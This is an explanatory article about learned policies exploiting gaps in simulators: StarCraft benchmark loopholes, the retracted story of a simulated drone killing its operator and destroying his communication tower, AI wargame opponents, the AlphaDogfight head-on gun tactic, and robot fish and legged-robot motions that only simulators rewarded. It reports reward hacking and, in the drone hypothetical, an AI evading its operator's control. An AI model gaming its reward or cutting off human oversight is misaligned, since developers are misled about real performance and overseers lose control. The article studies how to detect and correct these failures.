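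Dharna and colleagues say the designers patched the shield exploit, but it appeared again in the 2021 experiments on the released benchmark. Either the patch did not cover the default reward or it did not work in this battle. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives the same bonuses for kills and victory. The total reward can at least help reveal the exploit. *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can push it above 20, so a team that keeps exceeding 20 while winning less often has probably found the exploit.

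### Leaving the battlefield to win

A second behaviour in the same project exploited the simulator. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising in early experiments and the researchers believed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw units running out of the simulator's "field of control". The software then handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which fought the battle competently.

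The reward was not at fault in this case. Foerster says that these experiments used no reward shaping, meaning no extra points for intermediate achievements such as damage. The fault was in the software connecting the learned policies to the game, which let the game's stronger built-in AI take over and win for them when units crossed a boundary. Nothing equivalent happens on a real battlefield. The designers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. After that, running away would earn nothing, although the reward was the same.

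Dharna and colleagues present the escape as following the shield patch, but Foerster places it in the first experiments. Those experiments had no damage reward to exploit, so the escape may well have come first. The two cases therefore do not firmly establish that closing one loophole drove the agents to the other.

Another victory in the benchmark is harder to classify. In this battle, six Zealots face 24 weaker Zerglings, and the designers expected the Zealots to defend a narrow passage. The policies in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead sent one or two Zealots to draw most of the enemies away and die, while the others hid in a corner. The Zerglings then moved to the far side of the arena and waited. The hidden Zealots attacked them from behind and killed them one by one.

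The team won by sacrificing a decoy, which is a real tactic, but the plan worked because the scripted enemy stopped looking for survivors. If the script represents a human commander who would keep looking, this is a fidelity gap and the plan may be a simulator exploit. Testing the same policy against opponents who search the map could settle the question, but watching the winning battles cannot.

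### The drone that never killed its operator

The most famous story about a military AI gaming its simulator describes an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023. He described a drone that had to identify and target surface-to-air missiles, and Verdict quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation". In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to strike.

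According to PolitiFact's summary, he added that the drone, once trained not to kill the operator, destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

The story spread widely before the Society published a correction on 2 June. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. TWZ reports that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible.

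The story may be plausible, but a person chose its ending. There was no simulator to inspect and no training run to repeat, so the story is not evidence of how often such behaviour arises or how hard it is to prevent. It also leaves out conditions that a real experiment would have to meet: the simulator would have to represent the operator and the tower as things a missile could destroy, losing either would have to stop the vetoes without stopping the strikes, and training would have to lead the policy to these attacks.

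Even as a hypothetical, this story mainly illustrates a reward flaw. The drone earns points for destroying missiles and loses none for disobeying the operator. If a real drone had the same objective and its weapons still worked without the operator's approval, the attack would raise its score in reality too.

### AI players in military wargames

Armed forces use AI in simulated battles and plan to use much more of it. A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing forces and rules or software determine the results. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, director of the Department of the Air Force's Integrated Capabilities Office, said that the service would use AI tools to explore plans for both "blue", its own side, and "red", the adversary. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also describes a November 2025 request to industry, in which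 the Air Force sought AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against each other, against people or alongside them.

The Marine Corps has chosen a more limited trial. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes online battles between people and an AI adversary, involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The battles, scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, run in Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame. The company Strategy Robot developed the adversary, which the Marine Corps says uses game theory to generate plans and adapt them during play rather than following a script.

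An adversary that searches for good plans will test the wargame's rules more thoroughly than a scripted adversary would. If it finds that Command underrates a defence or lets a drone fly too far, it could win in ways that would fail at sea. Human players might then prepare for impossible attacks, as the hiders in hide-and-seek did. The tournament's review tool uses a language model and game data to help players improve their decisions. Experienced officers could use the same data to check whether the AI's victories made military sense.

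*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The title also gives the answer, "We Don't Know". It matters to planners whether escalation comes from the AI player, the scenario or the scoring rules, because each would need a different correction.

The documented exploits come from a hobby game and a video game, not from professional tools such as AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US Air Force uses to model missions. They therefore don't show that an agent has exploited a simulation used for military planning. Professional tools may have fewer faults, since analysts check them for serious use. But many military models and their results are secret, so an exploit in one might never become public.

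### Using loopholes to correct the model

There is a good argument for wanting AI to find loopholes in a wargame, because an absurd win shows where the model is faulty while there is still time to correct it. A planner who relies on a faulty model will draw faulty conclusions from it, with or without AI.

The Traveller tournaments support this argument. After a year of play, Housman could list more than a dozen problems and suggest a remedy for most of them. Human players had also found some of the loopholes, such as using robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots. Housman reports that in consolation rounds his changes led to more varied ship designs and tactics. This variety is a useful sign, because a serious loophole tends to make every competitive fleet look alike.

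The remedies also needed checking. Housman writes in his draft that 40 missiles of 50 kilograms make a metric ton, but the correct number is 20. His proposed magazines hold 30 to the ton, which matches neither figure. Comments inserted in the draft describe further problems, including that a new rule for concentrated fire might let a player hide a huge warship between two small fighters. Planners would have to run the search again after each change, as with patched physics engines.

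An unexpected victory may reveal a fault in the model or a sound tactic that the planners had missed. Telling which also requires independent evidence about what the rule should have been. Housman could settle the question of weightless missiles because the newer Traveller rules gave their weight. Armed forces can similarly measure a missile's range or a turret's ammunition, but they have much less evidence when an AI wins by exploiting the simulated decisions of an enemy commander. Niewood said that the Air Force does not really know how to incorporate the fog of war even for its own side, and suggested that AI personas of commanders might help. For China, as Losey notes, there is no recent major regional war to compare such personas with.

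## The AlphaDogfight Trials: winning with perfect information

Simulating a dogfight requires less judgement than designing a wargame, because engineers can compare a simulated F-16 with a real one. But the simulator's designers still have to decide what each side can see, what counts as a hit and what happens when the two aircraft get too close. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, those decisions influenced which tactics won and may have determined which AI won.

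The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether AI could learn close dogfighting with guns. As DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events. Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They competed in trials in November 2019 and January 2020, an online scrimmage in May 2020, and a final from 18 to 20 August 2020.

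On the first day of the final, the teams' AI pilots fought the laboratory's own, which ranged from a "zombie" that flew straight and level to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On the second day, every team fought every other team 20 times from a range of starting positions. The first day counted for 20 per cent of the score and the second for 80, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). The top four then played knockout matches of 20 engagements, starting from positions that favoured neither side.

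Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora 17–2 in one semifinal, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the other. Heron then beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Heron's AI pilot against other AI pilots.

Heron's AI, called Falco, then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Colin Price, who commanded a Navy fighter squadron, counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco and none by Banger.

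Lockheed's AI also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, as Pope, Ide and colleagues report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023). Like Falco, it took aggressive shots head-on and from the side. Because two separately trained systems beat expert pilots in a similar way, Falco's style is less likely to have been an accident of Heron's training.

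### What the simulator left out

The flight model was one of the simulator's strengths. JSBSim, an open-source program, calculated how each F-16 moved and rotated in response to its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's entry, consider it far more accurate than the simulators in most earlier research on AI air combat. The important gaps between the simulator and reality were in the sensors, the gun, the safety rules and the pilot's body.

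Each AI pilot received the exact position, speed, orientation and rotation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed, and an icon pointed towards the opponent whenever it was out of view, but he had to take all this in while flying. Hunt points out in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that an AI in a real aircraft would not have had such complete knowledge. Verger's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* quotes Banger as saying that technology can think and react faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment".

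Aircraft did damage without firing simulated bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone that extended 3,000 feet from the attacker's nose and 1 degree to either side. This meant the teams didn't have to teach their AIs when to fire, and it also made aiming easier.

First, the cone was wide. At a range of 3,000 feet it measured about 105 feet across, roughly three times the wingspan of an F-16, and an aim nearly a degree off did as much damage as a perfect one. Second, the damage was instant, so pointing straight at the target was enough. A real pilot has to aim where the target will be when the shells arrive. If shells travel at 3,000 feet per second, they take two-thirds of a second to reach an aircraft crossing 2,000 feet ahead at 500 miles per hour, which moves almost 500 feet in that time.

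Safety rules in training forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which excludes head-on attacks. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose: taking too much damage from the gun, or dropping below 1,000 feet, the altitude that stood for the ground. They mention no penalty for a collision.

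Banger also sat in an ordinary chair, so he felt none of the g-forces of a turning aircraft. In the last fight he turned at 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. Price explains that a real pilot at 9 g has to tense the legs and abdomen and control every breath to stay conscious. This gap helped Banger, as did the rule that the AI pilots could not learn during the event, while he could change his tactics between fights.

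### Why it paid to fly straight at the opponent

The damage depended on the distance d between the two aircraft, in feet. For each second that the opponent spent in the cone, it lost health equal to:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for distances from 500 to 3,000 feet

Outside that range the damage was zero. At 2,500 feet it was 0.2 per second, and at 1,000 feet it was 0.8, four times as much.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at v feet per second, and one of them keeps its aim on the other throughout. Closing from 3,000 feet to 500 takes 2,500/v seconds at an average damage rate of 0.5, so the total damage is 1,250/v. If both fly at 500 miles per hour, they close at about 1,470 feet per second, and the pass does 0.85 of damage in 1.7 seconds. Pope and colleagues do not give the starting health. If it was 1, a single good pass at that speed would nearly destroy an aircraft,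 and a slightly slower one would destroy it. This fits Overt Defense's observation that Falco sometimes won in one pass.

Most of this damage comes late in the approach. By the time the aircraft are d feet apart, the attacker has done a fraction ((3000 − d)/2500)² of the total, because both the time on target and the average damage rate grow with the distance covered. At 1,750 feet, halfway through the approach, it has done only a quarter. The rule thus favours whichever side keeps pointing at the other for longest, and the simulator did not penalise the risk of collision.

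Heron did not program this tactic. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, says that the reward depended mainly on the distance to the opponent and on how directly the aircraft's nose pointed at it. Heron trained a league of 102 AI pilots against each other, and the one it submitted had the equivalent of 31 years of flight time. Darcey believes that as the pilots became better at conventional manoeuvring, they could rarely get behind each other and many fights ended in draws. Pilots that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron selected the winners.

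Conventional manoeuvring produced draws because the two aircraft were identical and both pilots were good. A fighter that stays 1,000 feet behind its opponent does 0.8 of damage every second, which is far better than a single pass. But it has to reach that position first, whereas a head-on pass was available at the start of every neutral engagement.

The objective encouraged risk as well. Falco gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to its own safety, and Heron's lead developer, Ben Bell, said that it would take a head-on shot with a 51 per cent chance of a kill, according to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss costs w and turning away is worth nothing. A shot that wins with probability p, and otherwise loses, is worth taking if:

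p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the threshold is 50 per cent, which suits a tournament that counts wins. An air force that considers losing an aircraft nine times as bad as shooting one down is good should wait for a 90 per cent chance. A policy trained with w = 1 would take 50-50 gambles even in a perfect simulator, so this part of Falco's aggression came from the choice of objective. Bell said that Heron could adjust the AI to put more weight on its own safety.

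### What Lockheed rewarded

The simulator's own reward counted only damage, which an untrained policy almost never inflicts. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping, as the StarCraft researchers had. DeMay and colleagues warn that this method tends to encourage unintended behaviour. Lockheed's system had three policies for flying the aircraft, each with its own reward, and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second.

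Two angles explain the difference between the three. Let θ be the angle between the AI's nose and the opponent, and φ the angle between the opponent's tail and the AI. Both run from 0 to 180 degrees, and Lockheed divided them by 180 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so φ is 0 when the AI is directly behind its opponent and 1 when it is directly in front.

Lockheed's "control zone" policy learned to get behind the opponent, as pilots do. When the AI is behind, the main term of its reward is close to 1 − θ, where θ is zero for perfect aim. When the AI is in front, the term is close to −1 wherever its nose points, so even perfect aim from head on is penalised.

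For the other two policies, the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter", Lockheed replaced that term with:

−θ^(4/9)

The formula no longer includes a term for being behind the opponent. Perfect aim scores 0, the maximum, from any direction, and Pope and colleagues say that the shooters consequently learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The exponent also puts great weight on precision. An aim that is 1 degree off lowers the score by 0.10, whereas a penalty proportional to the angle would lower it by less than 0.006. A further bonus begins when θ falls below 1 degree, the edge of the simulated gun's cone.

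Lockheed thus wrote its rewards around the simulator's gun, but the rewards did not match the damage rule everywhere. In the final, its AI usually lost engagements in the first head-on exchange, though it often left Heron's with little health. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's AI appeared to stop attacking inside 800 feet and move into position for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. They suspect this came from training with ten times the normal health, which made early damage less urgent. They had also not given the AI information about its opponent's health, so it could let a nearly beaten opponent escape.

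The published formulas suggest another reason. Lockheed multiplied the bonus for good aim by a factor that falls to half at 1,000 feet and to less than 2 per cent at 800, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed near full strength down to about 500 feet. At close range, Lockheed's AI therefore had far more to gain by evading than by shooting. But in the simulator, the damage rate at 800 feet was 0.88 per second and still rising as the range closed. An aircraft that breaks off at that distance gives up 23 per cent of the damage it could do in a pass, enough to lose a close exchange.

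This mismatch was between Lockheed's reward and the tournament's scoring, and it seems to have made the AI's behaviour more sensible for a real aircraft. A pilot who breaks off at 800 feet has at least some chance of avoiding a collision.

### Two explanations for the final

Heron attributed its win to how Falco handled the controls. Bell told Aviation Week that Falco sent commands about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to send 50. With fewer chances to correct itself, Falco had to learn where the next three seconds of flight would take it, which made its flying smoother. When both aircraft pointed at each other, he said, the nose of Lockheed's aircraft would slip outside the 1-degree cone for fractions of a second, and Falco gained its lead in those moments. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft whose aim slips for a fifth of a second deals 0.16 less damage.

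Lockheed's account casts doubt on the explanation that Heron won through steadier aim. Lockheed's policies did issue 50 commands a second, but Pope and colleagues say that their AI scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's in the final. Its shots did less damage because it took them from farther away. If a "shot" here measures time on target, steadier aim cannot be the main reason Heron won, and persistence at close range is the better explanation. Neither team published a test in which only the control rate changed.

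### The altitude floor and the sixth decimal place

Both finalists also had trouble with parts of the simulator that had little to do with gunnery. In the earlier trials, Heron's AI pilots hit the 1,000-foot floor in almost half of their defensive situations. This was poor performance, since hitting the floor lost the fight. Heron made avoiding the floor a priority for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to exploit the old weakness by dragging Falco down to the floor, but Falco stayed above it and won.

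An altitude floor can also produce wins that mean little for real combat. When Lockheed tested its submitted version against its own conservative shooter, 5 of its 62 wins came from the opponent dropping below the floor. The floor was a rule, with 1,000 feet of air beneath it, and an enemy in war could fly through it. Any policy that learned to drive opponents below the floor would be relying on a fidelity gap.

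Lockheed's engineers also found that when they ran the same network with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about 0.000001. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the processors rounded numbers differently. The simulator applied these outputs 50 times a second, so the simulated aircraft soon drifted from its original path, which sometimes changed who won.

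To keep the two from diverging, Lockheed trained its policies with incoming measurements cut to six decimal places and outgoing commands cut to two. A difference of 0.000001 between two commands then disappears unless they lie on either side of a cut-off, which should happen about once in 10,000 commands. At four commands every fiftieth of a second, that is about once every 50 seconds, so the fix should make divergence rarer but not prevent it.

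No real sensor measures an opponent's position to six decimal places, so no one can predict a real fight whose outcome depends on the sixth decimal. One engagement is therefore weak evidence, and a team should compare win rates over many fights on the hardware that will run the policy. The policy wouldn't necessarily win less often in reality, because tiny differences might turn as many losses into wins as wins into losses.

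### Was the winning tactic a simulator exploit?

DARPA's programme manager, Javorsek, said that he had seen some peculiar behaviour and that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He was more confident the following March, when he presented the competition in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021) as proof that AI outperforms humans "in aspects of air combat", though he still listed validation and verification among the challenges.

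There is a good case for calling the tactic an exploit. It needed extremely fine aim, which the simulator made possible by supplying exact data, and the simulated gun required less precision than a real one would. The AI also flew at the other aircraft until a collision was close, with no penalty for the danger. Price, who was impressed by the AI, considers a head-on gunshot a low-probability shot even when the rules allow it, because the pilot has about three seconds to track, assess and fire while avoiding the other aircraft. When asked about critics who thought the AI had a large advantage, Heron's Darcey agreed that it did and said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

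The opposing case is that the training rules exist to protect pilots who are practising, and no enemy would obey them. Banger told Aviation Week that a human pilot who has trained under these rules may be uncomfortable taking a head-on shot, and that the AI would exploit this. But he also said that in combat against a single adversary he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, likewise treats the shot as an example of how AI can gain by fighting differently from people. He writes that "war isn't fair" and that armed forces will probably welcome superhuman precision, but adds that AI systems are often brittle when conditions change.

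Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different omissions. As with the Q\*bert bug, whether breaking the 500-foot and 135-degree limits is an exploit depends on what the program is meant to represent. If the simulator represents war, leaving out the limits is accurate, and breaking them is no exploit. Leaving out collisions is inaccurate, because two real fighters that meet at a closing speed of 1,000 miles per hour are both destroyed, whatever the rules are. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the 500-foot limit is also useful in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine.

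The effects of damage are another omission. Under the rules that Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could win with almost no health left, and nothing suggests that damage made it fly any worse. Heron's AI ended many of its fights with Lockheed's in that condition. A real fighter hit by that much gunfire might not get home, and an air force would hardly count the exchange as a victory.

### What each correction would remove

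The decisive experiment would be to correct the simulator and rerun the same policies, but nobody seems to have published it. The published rules still allow rough estimates of what each correction would change.

With realistic sensors, the AI would aim less precisely. At 1,500 feet, 1 degree corresponds to 26 feet, so misjudging the opponent's position by that much could leave the opponent outside the cone. A good camera might be accurate enough in a head-on pass, where the opponent is in plain view and hardly moves across the image. The loss of precision would probably be greater in a turning fight, because the simulator also gave the AI its opponent's exact position when a pilot would have lost sight of it.

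Real shells would mainly affect shots from the side. To know how far ahead of a crossing target to aim, the AI would need its accurate distance and speed as well as its direction. In a head-on pass the target flies down the line of fire, so the AI needs little lead. The narrower effective target would matter more there, because hits near the edge of the cone would become misses, especially at long range. How much of Falco's margin would remain depends on how close to the centre it usually aimed, and Heron's published remarks don't include that figure.

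Enforcing a safe distance would remove most of the damage from a head-on attack. The simulated gun did no damage inside 500 feet, but aircraft must start turning long before that to stay 500 feet apart. Suppose both aircraft approach at 500 miles per hour on a collision course and can turn at 9 g instantly. If both turn away, they must break off at about 1,900 feet to pass 500 feet apart, by which point an attacker has done only 19 per cent of the damage available in the pass. If only one turns away, it must do so at about 2,700 feet, by which point an attacker has done less than 2 per cent. If both turn away but pass only 100 feet apart, a distance at which Falco sometimes passed its opponent, they can keep aiming until about 900 feet and do about 70 per cent.

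When AI pilots later flew a real F-16 against another, the jets came as close as 2,000 feet in nose-to-nose passes, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. By the time they were that close, the AlphaDogfight rule would have awarded only 16 per cent of the damage for a full pass. The 135-degree limit would have banned the shot altogether.

A ban on head-on shots might have changed which of the two best systems won, as well as the size of their scores. Pope and colleagues say that whenever Lockheed's AI survived the first exchange with Heron's, it could generally gain a better position and keep it. This is Lockheed's account of a match it lost, but the accounts agree that Heron won mainly through early head-on attacks.

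Against Banger, the same ban would have taken away Falco's quickest wins but might not have reversed the result. Darcey points out that when Banger or Lockheed's AI refused the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them by conventional manoeuvring. Price was also struck by how efficiently Falco managed its speed and height and how well it held hard turns. Adding g-forces to the simulation, the only correction that clearly favours the AI, would have increased those advantages, because the AI could keep turning at 9 g while a human tired.

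The choice of opponents was another gap between the trials and real combat. Banger had trained for years under rules that discouraged the attack he faced, and he had only five fights to adapt. In early 2021, a player of combat flight games with the call sign "Ace" fought Falco in another five simulated fights. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that he lost the first several but then shot Falco down once, becoming the first human to do so. Heron credited him with "human adaptability and real-time learning that AI does not have (yet)" and said a best of seven would have been interesting.

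## Robots that learned motions only their simulator rewarded

Nobody seems to have rerun the AlphaDogfight policies in a corrected simulator. Such checks are much easier with small robots, because researchers can measure the machine, correct the simulator and reset the robot after a failure. Three studies from 2026 each trace a dubious but highly rewarded motion to a specific gap in a simulator. One also reports what happened when the real robot performed the motion.

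### A fish with two ways to swim

A robotic fish at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, has a rigid head, a flexible tail and one motor, which swings the tail by pulling on two cords. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) used MuJoCo, the physics engine behind hide-and-seek, to train a policy to steer the fish to a target. According to *Fluid forces*, a page of MuJoCo's manual, properly simulating a fluid would be too slow for the engine's intended uses, so it offers "stateless" models, which keep no record of how the water is moving.

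A real tail sheds swirls of water that go on affecting the fish after the stroke that made them. A stateless model leaves these out and calculates the force on each part of the body from that part's speed at that instant. If the tail swings A degrees to each side, f times a second, its peak speed v and the resulting thrust are:

v = A × 2πf

thrust ∝ v²

A tail that swings 30 degrees to each side 1.3 times a second (1.3 hertz, or Hz) has a peak speed of 30 × 2π × 1.3, or about 245 degrees per second. A tail that swings only 3 degrees to each side at 13 Hz has the same peak speed, so the model computes the same thrust for it. Doubling the smaller swing to 6 degrees at the same frequency would quadruple its thrust.

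The formula alone favours neither stroke, so even a slight advantage can determine which one a policy learns. For example, the reward for the policy that later swam in the pool included a small penalty for large actions, and a similar penalty would favour small strokes. Whatever the reason, when Maloney and colleagues let a policy command the motor's angle directly, it learned a small, fast flutter.

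One reason to doubt that the flutter would work in water is that the researchers fitted the fluid model to recordings of the real fish, mostly of tail movements between 1 and 4 Hz. The model did not include swirls, so the fit compensated with very large coefficients for the tail fin. The coefficient for resistance to rotation, for example, was 18.3, compared with 0.8 for the head. These values make up for the missing physics at the frequencies in the recordings, but they may not do so at 13 Hz.

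Second, the motor might be too weak to do this. Maloney and colleagues measured the motor's properties only after the pool tests. By their figures, swinging the rotor 3 degrees to each side at 13 Hz would take a peak torque of about 4 newton-metres, but the motor can supply only 2.3. The simulator that trained the pool policy used an idealised motor with a much lighter rotor, which would have needed only about 0.35 newton-metres.

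### Why a filter did not stop the flutter

Limiting the motor's speed would not rule out the flutter, because both strokes have the same peak speed. Varying the fluid coefficients during training would not distinguish the two strokes either, because any change affects the thrust of both equally.

Another obvious remedy is a filter that weakens rapid commands. A simple filter with a cutoff of 2 Hz multiplies the size of each swing by:

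1 / √(1 + (f/2)²)

With the filter, a command to swing 10 degrees at 2 Hz produces a swing of 7.1 degrees, and the same command at 10 Hz produces only 2.0 degrees. But the peak speed rises from 89 to 123 degrees per second, so the simulated thrust nearly doubles. The filter makes the flutter smaller without making it less rewarding, and the policy can respond by fluttering even faster.

Maloney and colleagues instead took direct control of the motor away from the policy. About 50 times a second, the policy sets six numbers that describe a repeating wave, and a program called a trajectory generator turns them into motor angles:

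θ = c + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

Here φ advances at the frequency the policy chooses, up to a fixed ceiling. The number c shifts the whole stroke to one side for turning, and the other four set the stroke's size and shape. During training the ceiling was 4 Hz, the top of the range in which the researchers had measured the fluid. With frequency capped, the fish could gain speed only by making larger strokes.

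To compare the policies, the researchers measured what share of the tail's "velocity power", or squared speed, came from movement below 4 Hz. In a motion that combined the two strokes above, the flutter would account for half of the squared speed but only 1 per cent of the squared displacement, so measuring squared displacement would have hidden the problem.

| Source of the movement | Share of velocity power below 4 Hz |
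|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Policy with the trajectory generator | 97% |
| Policy with direct control | 44% |
| Direct control with a filter, swimming forward | 93% |
| Direct control with a filter, when the stroke reversed | 68% |

All rows except the first come from simulation. Maloney and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled experiment, because they had trained the policies with different versions of the fluid and motor models. The generator does not confine the movement perfectly, because its formula contains a component at twice the chosen frequency, which can exceed 4 Hz.

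An earlier simulator of a similar fish set such a ceiling loosely. In *Simple Models, Real Swimming*, Michelis, Obayashi and colleagues (2026) fitted their fluid model to two runs, at 0.60 and 1.19 Hz. They capped the tail at 5 Hz, more than four times the faster frequency, "to keep results physically relevant". Their policy reached 93 per cent of its targets, but only in simulation, and it relied on tail measurements that the newer fish cannot make.

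### What happened in the pool

Maloney and colleagues ran the policy with the trajectory generator on the physical robot fish without further training. In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 stationary targets and within 20 centimetres of 13. In eight more trials, the researchers disturbed the fish, for instance by prodding it with a stick or stirring the water, and it came within 20 centimetres of seven targets. They placed the targets by hand, so these counts do not measure the success rate across the whole pool.

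The fish beat its tail at about 1.3 Hz, in large, smooth strokes. Yet only 62 per cent of its velocity power lay below 4 Hz, compared with 97 per cent in simulation. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had mistakenly configured the ceiling as 6 Hz instead of 4, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. Correcting for this brings the share to 77 per cent, but they could not explain the remaining difference. A limit on a policy's actions therefore needs to be checked on the finished machine.

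The pool tests show that a policy can transfer from a crude simulator to the real fish. The researchers expected the flutter not to transfer, and the torque figures support that expectation, but they never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish, so the flutter is only a probable simulator exploit.

### Feet that jittered across the floor

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing hardware test. It describes a four-legged robot with eight motors and a body 15 centimetres wide, designed for researchers who are used to working in simulation. The robot has a simulated counterpart in MuJoCo, and its reward is the distance it moves in the desired direction.

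Lupu and colleagues report that in early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. This slid the simulated robot forward, but the same leg motions did not move the real robot forward. They give no speeds or number of trials, but the result is still direct evidence that a motion rewarded in simulation failed on the real robot.

The researchers looked for the fault in how MuJoCo handles contact with the ground. They sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the robot drifted across the floor, then adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the drift stopped. This test needs no trained policy, so a developer can run it before training begins.

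They also made the simulated motors respond more gradually, with a time constant of 0.12 seconds. This works like the filter on the fish. It reduces a 1 Hz movement to 80 per cent of its commanded size and a 4 Hz movement to 31 per cent, but even at that size the 4 Hz movement is faster. The slower motors alone might therefore have left some reward for jittering, and the change to the contacts probably mattered more.

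After these corrections removed the exploit, Lupu and colleagues trained thousands of policies in simulation and picked about ten to test on the real robot. These policies moved the simulated robot at 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and all of them made the real robot walk in the right direction without further training.

But the best policy in simulation came only sixth on the robot, so a developer who installed the top-scoring policy would have chosen a mediocre one. The simulator's remaining errors changed the order of policies that all worked, though they were too small to make a useless motion look good.

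In separate experiments without a simulator, the robot learned to walk in about an hour from its own movements, starting with random actions. In this kind of training, jittering is rewarded only if it really moves the robot. The robot wore holes in its feet, and one leg broke during an experiment.

### A learned simulator that had never seen a fall

Faults in a learned simulator, such as the neural network that imitated Doom, are harder to describe than those in the fish and the Ant, which engineers could each explain in a sentence. ETH Zurich's Robotic World Model is also a neural network that acts as a simulator, in this case for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot about as heavy as a small adult. It uses the robot's last 32 states and commands to predict its state a fiftieth of a second later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so that a policy can practise inside the simulation.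 *Robotic World Model* (2025) reports that policies trained this way ran on the real ANYmal D and on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

In November 2026, an independent researcher published a detailed check of the system, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026). He rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code. He then trained it on the original researchers' released recording, which has 10,000 rows of data, or 200 seconds of walking. The robot trots throughout, at about twenty combinations of speed and turning rate. It never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one row.

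Singh trained policies inside three rebuilt simulators, then tested them in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, using a hand-built model of ANYmal D rather than a physical robot. All three policies fell in every one of their 80 test episodes. The model was good enough for the original researchers' own walking policy, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

The three policies earned high average rewards inside the learned simulators (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79). A policy trained in the original researchers' released simulator earned only 2.07, but it fell in just 10 per cent of its test episodes. The rewards are not strictly comparable, because the released simulator penalised uncertain predictions and the rebuilt ones did not. Even so, anyone who chose the policy with the highest simulated reward would have picked one that always fell.

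The lack of falls in the training data helps to explain this. A fall normally ends an episode and stops the reward, so a policy learns to avoid it. But a network trained without falls can match its training data perfectly by never predicting one. Singh's rebuilt simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, or about one. Even when he gave them the true movements leading up to a fall, they predicted it in no more than 12 per cent of cases. Movements that would have toppled the robot therefore kept earning reward.

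Singh calls this model exploitation. Some of the failure may instead be ordinary loss of performance, because fewer than 13 per cent of the speeds and turns that the policies practised were close to any in the recording. Both explanations can be true, because a policy given an unfamiliar command has to move into unfamiliar states, where it can learn whatever the network wrongly rewards.

### Why accurate predictions did not help

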